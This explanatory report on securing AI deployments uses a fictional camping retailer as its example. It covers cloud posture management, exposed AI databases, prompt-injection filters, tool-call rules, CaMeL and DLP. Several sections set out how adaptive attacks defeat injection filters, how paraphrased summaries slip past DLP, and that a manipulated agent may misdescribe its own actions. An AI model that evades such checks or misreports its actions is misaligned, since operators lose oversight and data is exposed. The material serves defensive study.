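NSS Labs' *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* (2026) gives Zscaler's cloud security service 98.85% for overall effectiveness. The test covered general threats to a company's network traffic, so the score doesn't measure the share of injected prompts that the service would catch.

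An engineer at Tarn can test an outbound rule simply by trying to reach a forbidden address from the customer-service agent's server and seeing whether the connection fails. Measuring how many malicious prompts a filter misses is harder because it takes a large and varied set of attacks, and the result may not hold for a different set.

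## What does cloud posture management check in an AI deployment?

Cloud security posture management (CSPM) reads the settings of a cloud account, compares them with a set of rules and reports any departures. It is meant to catch mistakes such as an engineer switching off the outbound firewall rule on Tarn's customer-service agent for a test and forgetting to switch it back on. Because it checks only configuration, it can't detect a customer talking the agent into a refund.

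### How CSPM works

*Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management* (Pathak, 2026) describes the four typical parts of a CSPM product. The first collects settings through the cloud provider's programming interface, and may also subscribe to a feed of changes. The second stores the settings as a table or as a graph of how the company's systems connect. The third checks the stored settings against rules, and the fourth ranks the results and sends them to the right people.

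At Tarn, the product might request the settings of every storage bucket (a container for files in the cloud). If one bucket's settings let anyone on the internet read its files, and a rule forbids this, the product reports a finding without needing to open the files.

The rules usually come in sets. In the CSPM product from Amazon Web Services (AWS), switching on a set switches on all of its checks, and customers can then disable individual ones, according to AWS's *Understanding security standards in Security Hub CSPM*. Disabling checks reduces noise, but a clean report then covers only the checks the company left on.

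Speed matters because outsiders are looking for the same mistakes. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) reports that internet-wide scanners index exposed AI services within hours of deployment. Pathak says CSPM products that rescan periodically do so every few minutes to every few hours, so an outsider could find an exposed service before a slow schedule detects it. Rules for newly disclosed software flaws take longer, from hours for urgent ones to days for routine ones, because the vendor has to prepare and distribute them.

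Pathak proposes generating those rules automatically from public lists of flaws and the customer's own inventory. In tests, this cut the delay between receiving new data and reporting a finding to tens of microseconds. However, the tests used an artificial inventory, and the method can't make the cloud provider's data arrive sooner. It also wouldn't help with a public bucket, because that is the customer's mistake, not a published flaw.

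A CSPM finding doesn't block anything by itself, so the opening remains until someone changes the setting. Some products can check a setting before it takes effect. Microsoft's *AI security posture management* describes scanning infrastructure as code, the files engineers use to define a cloud system before building it. If Tarn refused to deploy anything that failed such a scan, it would prevent the mistake instead of finding it later.

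### Four mistakes in one account

Suppose Tarn's engineers make four mistakes while working on the customer-service agent. They save old support chats in a public bucket as training files for a model they may build. They try out a cheaper model on a test server that anyone on the internet can use. They give the agent's role (the set of permissions it uses in the cloud account) full access to everything. Their debugging code writes the payment system's key to a log.

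| Mistake | What ordinary CSPM reads | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Public bucket | The bucket's access settings | That the bucket is public, but not what the files contain |
| Open model server | The firewall rules and the server's public address | The opening, but perhaps not the model behind it |
| Role with excess rights | The role's permissions | Blanket access, but not every narrower right the agent could do without |
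| Key in a log | Whether the log store is private and encrypted | Usually nothing about the key |

The public bucket is the easiest to find. But CSPM can't show whether it holds customers' addresses or product photos, so Tarn might treat an urgent finding as routine. Data security posture management (DSPM) can show this because it finds where sensitive data is stored.

Leaving a server open is an easy mistake because much of the software that runs models is designed for a trusted network. Hammouchi and Lenzini give the example of Ollama, a popular program for running models. By default it accepts connections only from its own machine, but the documented setup for several users opens it to the network. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) found that software intended for local or development use often exposes its internal functions without authentication. Hammouchi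 and Lenzini report that the study counted 320,102 publicly reachable services. Not all of them are mistakes, since some companies intend to offer a public service and many of the servers refuse unauthorised requests.

CSPM can easily flag a role that has full access to the account. A role that can read every order and issue any refund is harder to judge because the right limits depend on the agent's job. For example, Tarn wants a £50 ceiling on refunds, which a general rule would not include.

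The logged key is the hardest of the four for CSPM to find. Microsoft's *Security recommendations for Amazon Web Services (AWS) resources* includes a rule against storing AWS access keys in clear text. That rule can work when the key is in a setting that the product reads, but finding a key in a log takes a tool that searches the log's contents. The research organisation RAND recommends keeping such keys in a secret manager, a protected store that supplies them to software when needed. This keeps the key out of the source code, but the agent's code still has to fetch it and could write it to a log.

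### Chat records left open to the internet

In January 2025, Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, that was open to the internet without a password. Wiz's researchers first listed about 30 of DeepSeek's public web addresses, most of which looked harmless. They then checked for open ports (numbered entry points on a server) other than the standard web ones and found two, 8123 and 9000. Both led to the database.

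Wiz researchers could run commands on DeepSeek's database from a browser. One table held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys in plain text. Wiz says the exposure gave full control over the database, so an attacker could have altered data as well as read it. DeepSeek promptly closed off access after Wiz reported the problem.

An ordinary CSPM rule against database ports that accept connections from the whole internet would have caught this if it covered unusual ports. A rule limited to the standard web ports would have missed it, as Wiz did at first. CSPM might not have found the missing password, because passwords are set inside the database software. It probably wouldn't have found the keys in the log either, but closing the port would have kept outsiders away from them. All of this assumes that the database was in a cloud account that DeepSeek had connected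 to a CSPM product, and Wiz doesn't say where it was running.

A 2026 case is closer to Tarn's situation. In *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident*, Fowler describes finding three public databases with about 3.7 million records from the customer-service AI of Sears Home Services, a US home repair business. The databases had no passwords or encryption. The records included chats, call recordings, customers' addresses and details of the chatbot's internal logic. Security Magazine's *3.7M Records Exposed, Many Belonging to Sears Home Services* (2026) reports that one file held 54,359 complete chat logs.

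A company's data can be exposed through a supplier's cloud storage, which the company's own CSPM can't check. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews reported a public storage bucket at 302.ai, a service that gives businesses access to other companies' models. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), the bucket held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs. Some came from a manufacturer's customer-support chatbot. A basic check for public storage would have found the bucket, but the manufacturer's CSPM couldn't have run one because the bucket belonged to 302.ai. The researchers found no evidence that anyone malicious had downloaded the files.

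Wiz concludes from the DeepSeek case that the immediate risks to AI applications come from the infrastructure around them. Wiz sells cloud security products, and these cases were found by people looking for open databases, so they can't establish how common such mistakes are compared with prompt injection. They do show that anyone with a web browser can sometimes get an AI system's data without tricking a model.

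### What AI-SPM adds

AI security posture management (AI-SPM) extends CSPM to models, training data and agents. It starts with an inventory. For Tarn's customer-service agent, a useful inventory would list the rented model, the agent, the tool servers it calls and the data that moves between them. Microsoft (2026) says companies need to understand what each agent can do, what it connects to and which risks it introduces.

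Microsoft's product compiles an "AI bill of materials", a list of an AI system's components and data, and checks AI software libraries for known flaws. Microsoft says the product finds workloads on two of Microsoft's own AI services and on Amazon Bedrock, where AWS customers rent models. Microsoft doesn't list ordinary servers with a model program installed, so Tarn's test server might be missing from the AI inventory even though a plain firewall check would flag it.

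AI-SPM can also connect findings to show how an attacker might combine them. Microsoft's attack path analysis looks for routes to the data that companies use to train models or ground them (link them to particular documents). For example, if Tarn's open test server had permission to read a private bucket of customer chats, a stranger could reach the chats from the internet through the server, even though neither setting might look urgent separately.

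Another addition is rules written for AI services. AWS's *AI Security Best Practices standard in Security Hub CSPM*, which AWS released on 30 June 2026, has 31 checks. Thirteen concern encryption and another 13 concern network isolation or private connections. The remaining five cover:

- authorisation for the gateways that agents use to reach tools
- session recording for agents' custom browsers
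- administrator rights on notebooks, which are workspaces for writing and running code
- supported software for those notebooks
- spare capacity for models in production.

Most of these are familiar cloud checks applied to new kinds of asset. They are still useful, since CSPM can report that a new kind of gateway accepts requests from anyone only if a rule covers that kind of gateway. But they don't address the new problems agents bring. For example, one check requires cloud customers to encrypt agent memory with a key they manage. That helps against someone who steals the stored files, but not against a customer who gets Tarn's agent to save a false note.

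AWS's *Security Checks Reference* lists 51 checks for a separate AWS assessment tool, on topics including permissions, logging and guardrails. A guardrail check can show that Tarn has attached a filter to its model, but not how many attacks the filter misses.

Inventories are also expanding beyond the cloud. A preview of Microsoft's agent inventory includes local agents found on endpoints, so it partly duplicates what EDR products now offer.

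### What neither finds

If a customer hides an instruction in a message to Tarn's agent, no setting changes. The bucket stays private, and the role's permissions and the firewall's rules stay the same. CSPM and AI-SPM would therefore report the same results before, during and after the attack.

They also miss harmful sequences of permitted actions. It is reasonable to let the agent look up orders and reply to customers, but it could look up one customer's address and include it in a reply to another. Posture management might have flagged that the agent could read every customer's orders, giving Tarn a chance to narrow that access in advance.

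Tarn's CSPM also cannot check the office assistant, because the assistant runs in the vendor's account and CSPM can read only the accounts that Tarn connects. Tarn still controls some of the assistant's settings, but other products check those. In its deployment guidance, Microsoft assigns CSPM to AI applications that customers build on its cloud, and a different product to those they rent ready-made. For Copilot Studio agents, Microsoft moves posture management from its cloud security product to its products for cloud applications and data. A company that buys only the cloud security product could get a clean report without having its assistants checked.

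CSPM partly covers the coding agent. It can find excessive permissions in the cloud account that the developer's keys give access to, but it doesn't check the project files on the laptop or the commands the agent runs there.

### Posture management and workload protection

Cloud workload protection monitors code while it runs on servers, in containers or as serverless functions. It looks for events such as an unexpected program starting, much as EDR does on a laptop. Vendors often sell it in the same package as CSPM, which makes the two easy to confuse. Microsoft lists posture management for AI infrastructure separately from threat protection for AI services.

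Posture management can check whether threat monitoring is turned on. For example, one check in AWS's *Security Checks*, a sample report, confirms that a customer has switched on GuardDuty, AWS's threat monitoring service. The check passes if GuardDuty is running, whether or not it ever detects an attack.

Both kinds of product would have something to find in an attack that Hammouchi and Lenzini recorded. They built a honeypot, a decoy system meant only to attract attackers, that imitated AI services without running a model or any code that visitors sent. One decoy posed as LiteLLM, an AI gateway. In vulnerable versions of LiteLLM, an attacker can start a program on the server through a feature for testing connections to tools. Three sources tried this on the decoy, sending a program designed to collect cloud credentials.

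On a real server, CSPM could have warned that the gateway was reachable from the internet or that its version had a known flaw. Workload protection could have detected the gateway starting a strange program and perhaps stopped it before it collected any keys. But neither would normally flag an undeserved refund.

### Which layer it belongs to

Practitioners place posture management in different layers because it checks settings that belong to several of them. Microsoft groups its AI recommendations under identity, data security and internet exposure, which correspond to three of the five layers. RAND instead groups access control, data protection, firewalls and monitoring under cloud computing. Its monitoring entry covers both configuration problems and abnormal activity, so it combines posture management with workload protection.

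Cloud engineers usually run CSPM because they manage the accounts it reads. The application team tends to handle checks on infrastructure as code because its developers write the files. As a result, an identity team might be responsible for the agent's permissions but never receive the finding that those permissions are too broad.

To work out coverage, it makes more sense to assign each check to the layer it protects than to put the whole product in one layer. Tarn would then list the public bucket under data, the open server under network and the agent's role under identity. It would also need to record who can change each setting. In a company of Tarn's size, the same cloud engineer may be able to change all three.

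## What do input filters, output filters and tool-call rules add?

Input filters check the text that goes into a model, and output filters check the text that comes out. Most other controls never inspect this text. Both kinds of filter estimate whether text is dangerous, so both make mistakes. A tool-call rule is ordinary code that decides whether an action may go ahead, regardless of what text the model has read.

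### How the filters work

Most input filters use one of three methods. A pattern filter searches for fixed words and phrases. A classifier is a small model trained on examples of attacks and harmless prompts. It scores each text, and the application blocks anything above a chosen threshold. A judge is a second general-purpose language model that the application prompts to check whether a text contains an attack.

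Pattern filters take little compute but are crude. In *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a test of prompt injection detectors, a pattern filter caught only 3.5% of attacks in the main test set, yet flagged 23% of harmless prompts on subjects such as security. Judges are more flexible but slow. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 3.9 seconds for a judge that used GPT-5.5, compared with about 45 milliseconds for small classifiers. A customer waiting for a reply would notice the delay, especially if the agent called the judge again for every document.

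Tarn could run an input filter in the customer-service agent's own code or in an AI gateway. The filter should check customers' messages as well as retrieved documents and tool results, which is where indirect injections arrive. Only the office assistant's vendor can put a filter at the point where the assistant reads an email.

An output filter sits between the model and whatever receives its output, and can use the same three methods. If it flags a reply, the application typically sends a standard refusal instead. It can catch an injection that the input filter missed, but only if the damage appears in the text. It might flag a reply containing another customer's address, but it wouldn't catch an undeserved refund. Since chatbots send replies in pieces, the application has to hold the text back for checking or risk flagging a sentence that the customer has already half read.

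Some output filters check an agent's actions instead of its replies. AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's LlamaFirewall, gives a second model the user's original request and a list of the agent's actions, and has it judge whether the latest action serves some purpose other than the user's. AlignmentCheck leaves out the documents the agent has read, so any text injected into them never reaches the second model.

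A stricter input check converts outside content into a fixed format before the agent receives it. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) includes this check in its design for an agent that deals with outside services. A field that accepts only a delivery date can't contain instructions, but few emails fit into such fields.

### Why filters can only estimate

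A model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model's training teaches it to follow instructions wherever they appear. A filter therefore has to guess from the wording whether text will act as a command.

The wording of a message often doesn't show whether it is an injection. "Please send the latest price list to our new address" is a normal line in a supplier's email, but it becomes an injection if an assistant acts on it without the employee's knowledge. A filter that blocked every such sentence would also block much of Tarn's ordinary mail. Classifiers and judges are models too, so an attacker can try to mislead them as well as the assistant.

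A filter's miss rate is the share of attacks it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging an input reduces misses but raises false positives. Lan and colleagues tuned their judge to miss as few attacks as possible. On the examples they used for tuning, it caught every attack but flagged 98.6% of the harmless inputs.

### Why most alarms can be false

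Suppose one in 10,000 requests to Tarn's customer-service agent is an attack, and a filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. The filter would sort a million requests as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The filter raises about 105 false alarms for every true one, and fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. In general, if *a* is the share of requests that are attacks, *c* the share of attacks caught and *f* the false-positive rate, then:

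share of alarms that are real = *ac* / (*ac* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

A better catch rate barely helps. Even if the filter caught every attack, Tarn would still get 100 false alarms for each true one. To get only one false alarm for each true one, it would need a false-positive rate of about one in 10,500. With 10,000 requests a day, the original filter would raise about 100 alarms daily. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take more than three hours. If Tarn blocked flagged requests automatically, one harmless request in 100 would fail.

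The result depends heavily on how common attacks are. If 2% of requests were attacks, the same filter would raise about two true alarms for every false one. For this reason, a filter can look better in published tests than in daily use. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) examined 11 evaluations of tools that look for signs of hijacking in agents' tool-call records. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied the share.

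Abbasi and colleagues then tested several such detectors themselves. One gave a random attack a higher score than a random harmless session 88% of the time. If 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise 12.2 false alarms for every true one. At one attack per 10,000 sessions, the same error rates would give about 2,500 false alarms for every true one. AlignmentCheck ranked sessions better, scoring the attack higher 93% of the time. But with an open model as the judge and its standard decision rule, fewer than one in ten alarms would be real at the 2% attack rate.

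The 1% false-positive rate in the Tarn example is within the range researchers have measured. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service on a set of harmless prompts. At 0.1%, Tarn would have about 11 false alarms for each true one if the filter still caught 95% of attacks. Llama Guard 4 caught between 49% and 100% of attacks, depending on the type. Those attacks were jailbreaks, in which the users themselves try to get around a model's safety rules.

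### Tests with fixed attacks

Lan and colleagues at eBay ran one of the largest recent comparisons, with 47,611 inputs. They tested two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 classifier, the GPT-5.5 judge, and Jev, a commercial model that outputs probabilities for decisions. The table shows the results at each filter's default threshold.

| Filter | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs flagged | Average time |
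|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 91% | 14% | 46 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 93% | 10% | 44 ms |
| Jev | 65% | 5% | 191 ms |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 17% | 13% | 3,890 ms |

When Lan and colleagues held each filter's false-positive rate to 1%, the best of them caught 12.5% of attacks, far below the 95% in the Tarn example. The test was harder than ordinary traffic because it included harmless prompts that resemble attacks. About 86% of the attacks came from a single benchmark of injections hidden in other content, so the results are better evidence about email and documents than about a customer's own messages.

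Passing doubtful inputs to a better reviewer helped little when Lan and colleagues tested it. They combined each of the other filters with the GPT-5.5 judge, tuned to avoid misses. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, each combination had to send the judge over 91% of all inputs, and it still blocked at least 40% of the harmless ones.

Shire and Kim's best classifier wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts in the main test set, but about 31% of harmless prompts on security and related subjects from public collections. Training it on more harmless prompts about these subjects nearly solved the problem for prompts the researchers had written themselves, but not for those from the public collections. These false alarms matter more for a company whose staff often discuss security, such as a software firm, than for a camping shop.

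Output filters often check for harmful content, but tests of harmful-content filters can contradict each other. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that Google's ShieldGemma 9B missed 50% of harmful items and wrongly flagged only 4% of harmless ones. In *TRACE* (2026), which tested 18 models on prompts, reasoning and final replies, the ShieldGemma models consistently had far more false alarms than misses. A buyer should therefore test a filter on samples of the company's own traffic before relying on published rates.

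A high miss rate matters more when the missed attacks are effective. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) ran the attacks against models and found that those two production detectors had missed worked 39% to 44% of the time, about as often as those they had caught.

### Tests in which the attacker adapts

A fixed test uses attacks that somebody wrote before seeing the filter. Real attackers can try an attack, see whether it works and change it. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues tested eight defences against attackers who could do this, and the attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence.

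*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 defences, most of which had shown near-zero attack success in their original evaluations. Four were filters: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor and PIGuard. An automated search that repeatedly revised its attacks based on earlier results succeeded more than 90% of the time against each of the first three filters and 71% of the time against PIGuard.

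These rates are close to a worst case. The search had plenty of computing power and received the filter's decision and confidence score after each attempt, whereas a stranger emailing Tarn would usually learn much less. But people also produced hundreds of successful attacks across the filters in a competition that Nasr and colleagues ran with over 500 participants.

Later tests found larger differences between filters. *CounterSteer* (2026) gave an automated attacker six rounds to improve its attacks on agents. The paper proposes a rival defence, so it is unlikely to overstate how well filters work. The figures below are the share of attacks that succeeded.

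| | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67% | 73% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 53% | 67% |
| PIGuard | 17% | 36% |

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences including PIGuard did well against fixed attacks but let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. That test used a small model and 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so it probably overstates the danger. Together, the results suggest that a good filter makes adaptive attacks harder, and that how much harder depends on the model behind it and the attacker's effort.

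### The case for keeping filters

Nasr and colleagues say detectors are fairly easy to deploy and can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, and they don't advise companies to remove their filters. If most people who attack Tarn's agent copy an injection they found online, a filter could stop many of these attacks, leaving fewer incidents to investigate.

Filters can also make attacks take more time and effort. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement, reports that the institute's testers got around the safeguards of every system they tried, but that the time they needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. This is only indirect evidence for filters, because those safeguards protect against misuse by users and not all of them are filters.

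The filter's other benefit is its alerts, which Tarn can make more useful by counting them per customer. If harmless messages set off the filter 1% of the time, independently, about one harmless customer in 9,000 would set it off three or more times in ten messages. Someone who tries ten attacks that the filter is good at catching would almost certainly set it off at least three times. In practice, false alarms aren't independent, since a customer with a hacked account may mention it in every message. Counting alerts also doesn't help if the attacker succeeds on the first try.

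Reducing the volume of attacks isn't enough when one success could do serious damage. The same problem affects a model's own resistance to injection. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Narisetty and colleagues cite a separate test of Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with 100.

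### Rules in code outside the model

Tool-call rules control how the model uses tools, without trying to recognise attacks. An allow list limits which tools it can use, and an argument check examines the details of each call.

For Tarn's refund tool, the code could check that the order belongs to the signed-in customer, the refund is no more than the customer paid, and the money goes back to the original card. A customer might persuade the model to try sending the money to a different card, but the code would block the refund. Like the firewall's outbound rule, these checks don't depend on how the customer words the message.

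How much tool-call rules help depends on how precise they are. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested 33 harmful variants of tool calls against four sets of rules.

| Rules | Example at Tarn | Harmful variants allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool allow list | The agent may issue refunds but not delete orders. | 27 of 33 |
| Simple argument checks | A refund may not exceed £50. | 18 of 33 |
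| Thorough argument checks | The same limit, with code that handles unusual ways of writing an amount. | 6 of 33 |
| Rules tied to the task, with limits on where confidential data can go | A refund may go only to the order this customer is asking about. | 1 of 33 |

An allow list of tools stops few harmful calls on its own because most of them use a tool that the agent legitimately needs. Two products could both truthfully advertise "argument validation" even if one runs simple checks and the other thorough ones, so buyers can't rely on the term alone.

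Aljumaily and colleagues also tested the strictest rules with two small open models. The models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attacks, but the rules let through 1.3% and 7.7%. Marking untrusted text and using a detector did worse on the smaller model, at 12%, but better on the larger one, at 0%. The attacks were fixed, so the test doesn't show how well either defence would work against an attacker who adapts.

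Narisetty and colleagues ran a small test of Progent, a system that checks each tool call against privilege rules, using an open model on AgentDojo, a common benchmark for attacks on agents. Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a hand-written attack aimed at Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the team tried only one kind of adaptive attack on one fairly weak model, which is far less testing than Nasr and colleagues did on the filters.

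Rules can't stop the misuse of an action they allow. If a customer falsely claims that a tent pole broke and asks for a £40 refund on a genuine order, the request passes every check. In simulations by Aljumaily and colleagues, most of what got past the strictest rules misused an allowed action, for example by putting a false statement in a report the agent was supposed to write.

Tool-call rules are also harder to write for some tools than for others. A rule for refunds can check the order number and the amount, but a coding agent's shell accepts almost any command, so no short list of allowed commands covers everything a developer might need. A sandbox is usually a better way to limit the shell.

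### Human approval

For actions that are too varied for a rule to cover but too risky to run automatically, the application can pause, show a person the proposed action and continue only if that person approves. It should show the tool call itself, including the actual recipient and amount, because a model that has been manipulated may also give a misleading description of the action.

Review is weak against repeated requests. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves 10% of harmful requests. An attacker who can trigger ten requests then has a 65% chance of getting at least one approved (1 − 0.9¹⁰), even if the reviewer never gets tired. Aljumaily and colleagues suggest an approval budget, which automatically refuses further requests after a set number. With a budget of three, the attacker's chance falls to 27%.

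The simulations also included an attacker in full control of the model. With human approval but no rules, a severe action got through in nearly 93% of cases if the reviewer never tired, and in every case if the reviewer became fatigued. With strict rules in place, requiring approval only for severe actions produced about three requests for every ten harmless tasks. Also requiring it for less serious actions after the agent had read untrusted content raised that to nearly six. The simulations used a formula for the reviewer, so these figures illustrate the problem but don't measure how well real employees would do.

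### CaMeL

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, restructures the agent so that untrusted text can't determine which actions it takes. It builds on Willison's idea of using one model to plan and another to read. Suppose a Tarn employee asks such an assistant to summarise the week's supplier emails and send the summary to Priya, a colleague.

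1. The planning model sees the employee's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, has them summarised and sends the result to Priya.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program and fetches the emails.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the emails and returns a summary.
4. The interpreter labels the summary with where its contents came from and who may read them.
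5. Before the summary goes out, a policy written in code compares those labels with the recipient.

If one email contains an instruction to find supplier contracts and send them to a stranger, the instruction may affect the quarantined model, but that model can't search or send anything. The planning model never receives the instruction, and the program has no step that looks for contracts. The attacker could still make the summary misleading.

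The labels are needed because an attacker may be able to change the data used in a step without adding a new step. If the employee had asked the assistant to send the summary to "the address in the latest email", a stranger could have supplied that address. With the labels, the policy could have refused to send confidential material there.

On AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it. Narisetty and colleagues report that none of the injection attacks CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded, and that it used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Completing 7 percentage points fewer tasks is acceptable for an agent that handles payments, but perhaps not for one that only drafts replies.

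CaMeL's creators showed that it can still leak information through side channels, where an observer learns something from a program's behaviour without seeing the data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises CaMeL and FIDES, a similar system that labels data, for building the split between two models rigidly into their designs.

### What came after CaMeL

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, by planning the possible steps before the agent looks at any screenshots. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends it with checks on the plan itself, whereas CaMeL applies its policies only when the program is about to use a tool.

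Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL's protection can fail when agents give work to each other, even if each agent uses it. The first agent treats an email as untrusted data but may include its text in a request to a second agent, which treats the whole request as trusted instructions. Their version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter prevents the first agent from mixing them.

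Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks on each model. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. Without either defence, no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 and 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. That weakens the case for using CaMeL with the strongest models, but the test used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the GPT-5.5 result as general immunity.

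These defenses still substantially reduce task completion. On AssetOpsBench, a separate benchmark of professional tasks, using CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest. Better models seem to work around the restrictions more easily, although even their completion rates fell by more than the 7 points in the original AgentDojo result.

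The design struggles most with tasks that can't be planned in advance. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests agents on changing tasks in which some of the instructions they encounter are legitimate and helpful. Nearly all the defences that did well on older benchmarks struggled. With every model tested, CaMeL let no attacks through on AgentDyn but also completed no tasks, according to *AutoDojo* (2026). *AutoDojo* also notes that CaMeL needs extensive policies for each set of tasks, so some of the failure may reflect how much setup it requires.

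Tarn's staff often want the office assistant to do what an email asks, such as fill in a supplier's form or book the meeting it proposes. A design that never lets an email choose the next step rules out some of that work, while a filter allows it but leaves some risk. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, David C advises that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

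## What can data controls protect once a model can read the data?

Most data controls work on files and emails, which have an owner, a list of people who may open them and fixed wording. When a model writes new text from these sources, that text has none of the original protections unless the application adds them.

### Labels and encryption

A sensitivity label is a tag such as "Public" or "Confidential" that a person or an automatic rule attaches to a file or email. According to Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels*, the label is plain text in the item's metadata (information stored alongside the contents). It stays with the file wherever someone saves it, and other companies' products can read it. A label can be set to add a watermark or encrypt the contents, but without such settings it blocks nothing until another control reads it and acts.

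Microsoft warns that files in SharePoint, its service for storing and sharing files, don't inherit the label of the site they're in. If a company labels only the site as confidential, a rule that looks for files with that label would skip the site's files.

Ordinary encryption protects stored files from someone who steals a disk, but it doesn't hide them from an assistant, because the service decrypts files for anyone with permission and the assistant uses its user's permissions. Even files encrypted with a customer's own root key remain available to Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Microsoft.

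Encryption that carries usage rights does restrict an assistant. In Microsoft's system, the VIEW right lets someone read a file and the EXTRACT right lets them copy text out of it. If an employee has only VIEW, Copilot can link to the file but won't summarise it. One exception is the Edge browser, where Copilot can use an encrypted document from the open tab even if the employee lacks EXTRACT, unless the company also runs DLP in Edge.

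### How DLP recognises sensitive content

DLP can act on a label or examine the content itself. Suppose Tarn's HR department has a spreadsheet of next year's pay rises that includes the note "Dana Whitlock (T-20418) will go from £54,000 to £61,500 on 1 April."

A pattern rule looks for text in a set format, such as a T followed by five digits. It is easy to write, but it would also flag a tent's product code in the same format. Exact data matching looks for real values from a company database, such as Dana's staff number close to Dana's surname. The DLP product typically stores these values as hashes, which are codes computed from the originals that are hard to reverse. Exact matching raises fewer false alarms than a pattern rule, but Tarn has to update the list whenever someone joins.

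Fingerprinting detects the wording of a particular document, often by storing hashes of short runs of words. A classifier scores how closely a text resembles examples of a type of document, such as pay documents. It can detect a document nobody has registered, but it makes the same kinds of mistakes as the classifiers in input filters.

Paraphrasing defeats most of these methods. A product that fingerprints every run of five words would take eight fingerprints from the 12-word note about Dana. Changing "go" to "rise" would stop five of them from matching. An assistant might change much more and write "From spring, Dana in purchasing will earn about 14% more, a little over sixty thousand pounds," which has no five-word run in common with the note.

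| Method | Note copied word for word | Assistant's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern for staff numbers | Match | No match |
| Exact match on surname and staff number | Match | No match |
| Fingerprint of the note | Match | No match |
| Classifier for pay information | Probable match | Possible match |

A summary can get past DLP without anyone trying to evade it, because summarising rewords the text. Models often repeat names and figures exactly, so exact matching will still catch some summaries. But an employee who wanted to leak the figures could ask the assistant to round them and leave out the surnames.

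### One spreadsheet, from storage to email

Assume Tarn's office assistant works like Copilot. The pay spreadsheet has a "Confidential" label but no encryption, and HR has accidentally shared it with the whole company. A purchasing manager asks the assistant what the team will cost next year, then pastes the answer into an email to a friend at another firm.

| Step | Label | Permission | DLP match |
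|---|---|---|---|
| File in storage | In the file's metadata | The storage service checks it | All four methods can work |
| Search index | Survives if the index keeps it with the entry | Survives if the search applies the file's access list | The text still matches, if a tool scans it |
| Retrieved passage | Still traceable to the file | The search has already checked it | The passage may be too short to trigger a rule |
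| Prompt | Not attached to the text | Not attached to the text | Microsoft's prompt check skips retrieved text |
| Summary | On screen only | None | Survives only if the wording or figures do |
| Pasted email | The email has its own label, or none | The friend needs no right to the file | A mail check can catch copied text but may miss a paraphrase |

The index holds a searchable version of the spreadsheet's text. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) explains that Copilot searches the index with the permissions of the person asking. The purchasing manager has access to the spreadsheet, so the search returns a few rows.

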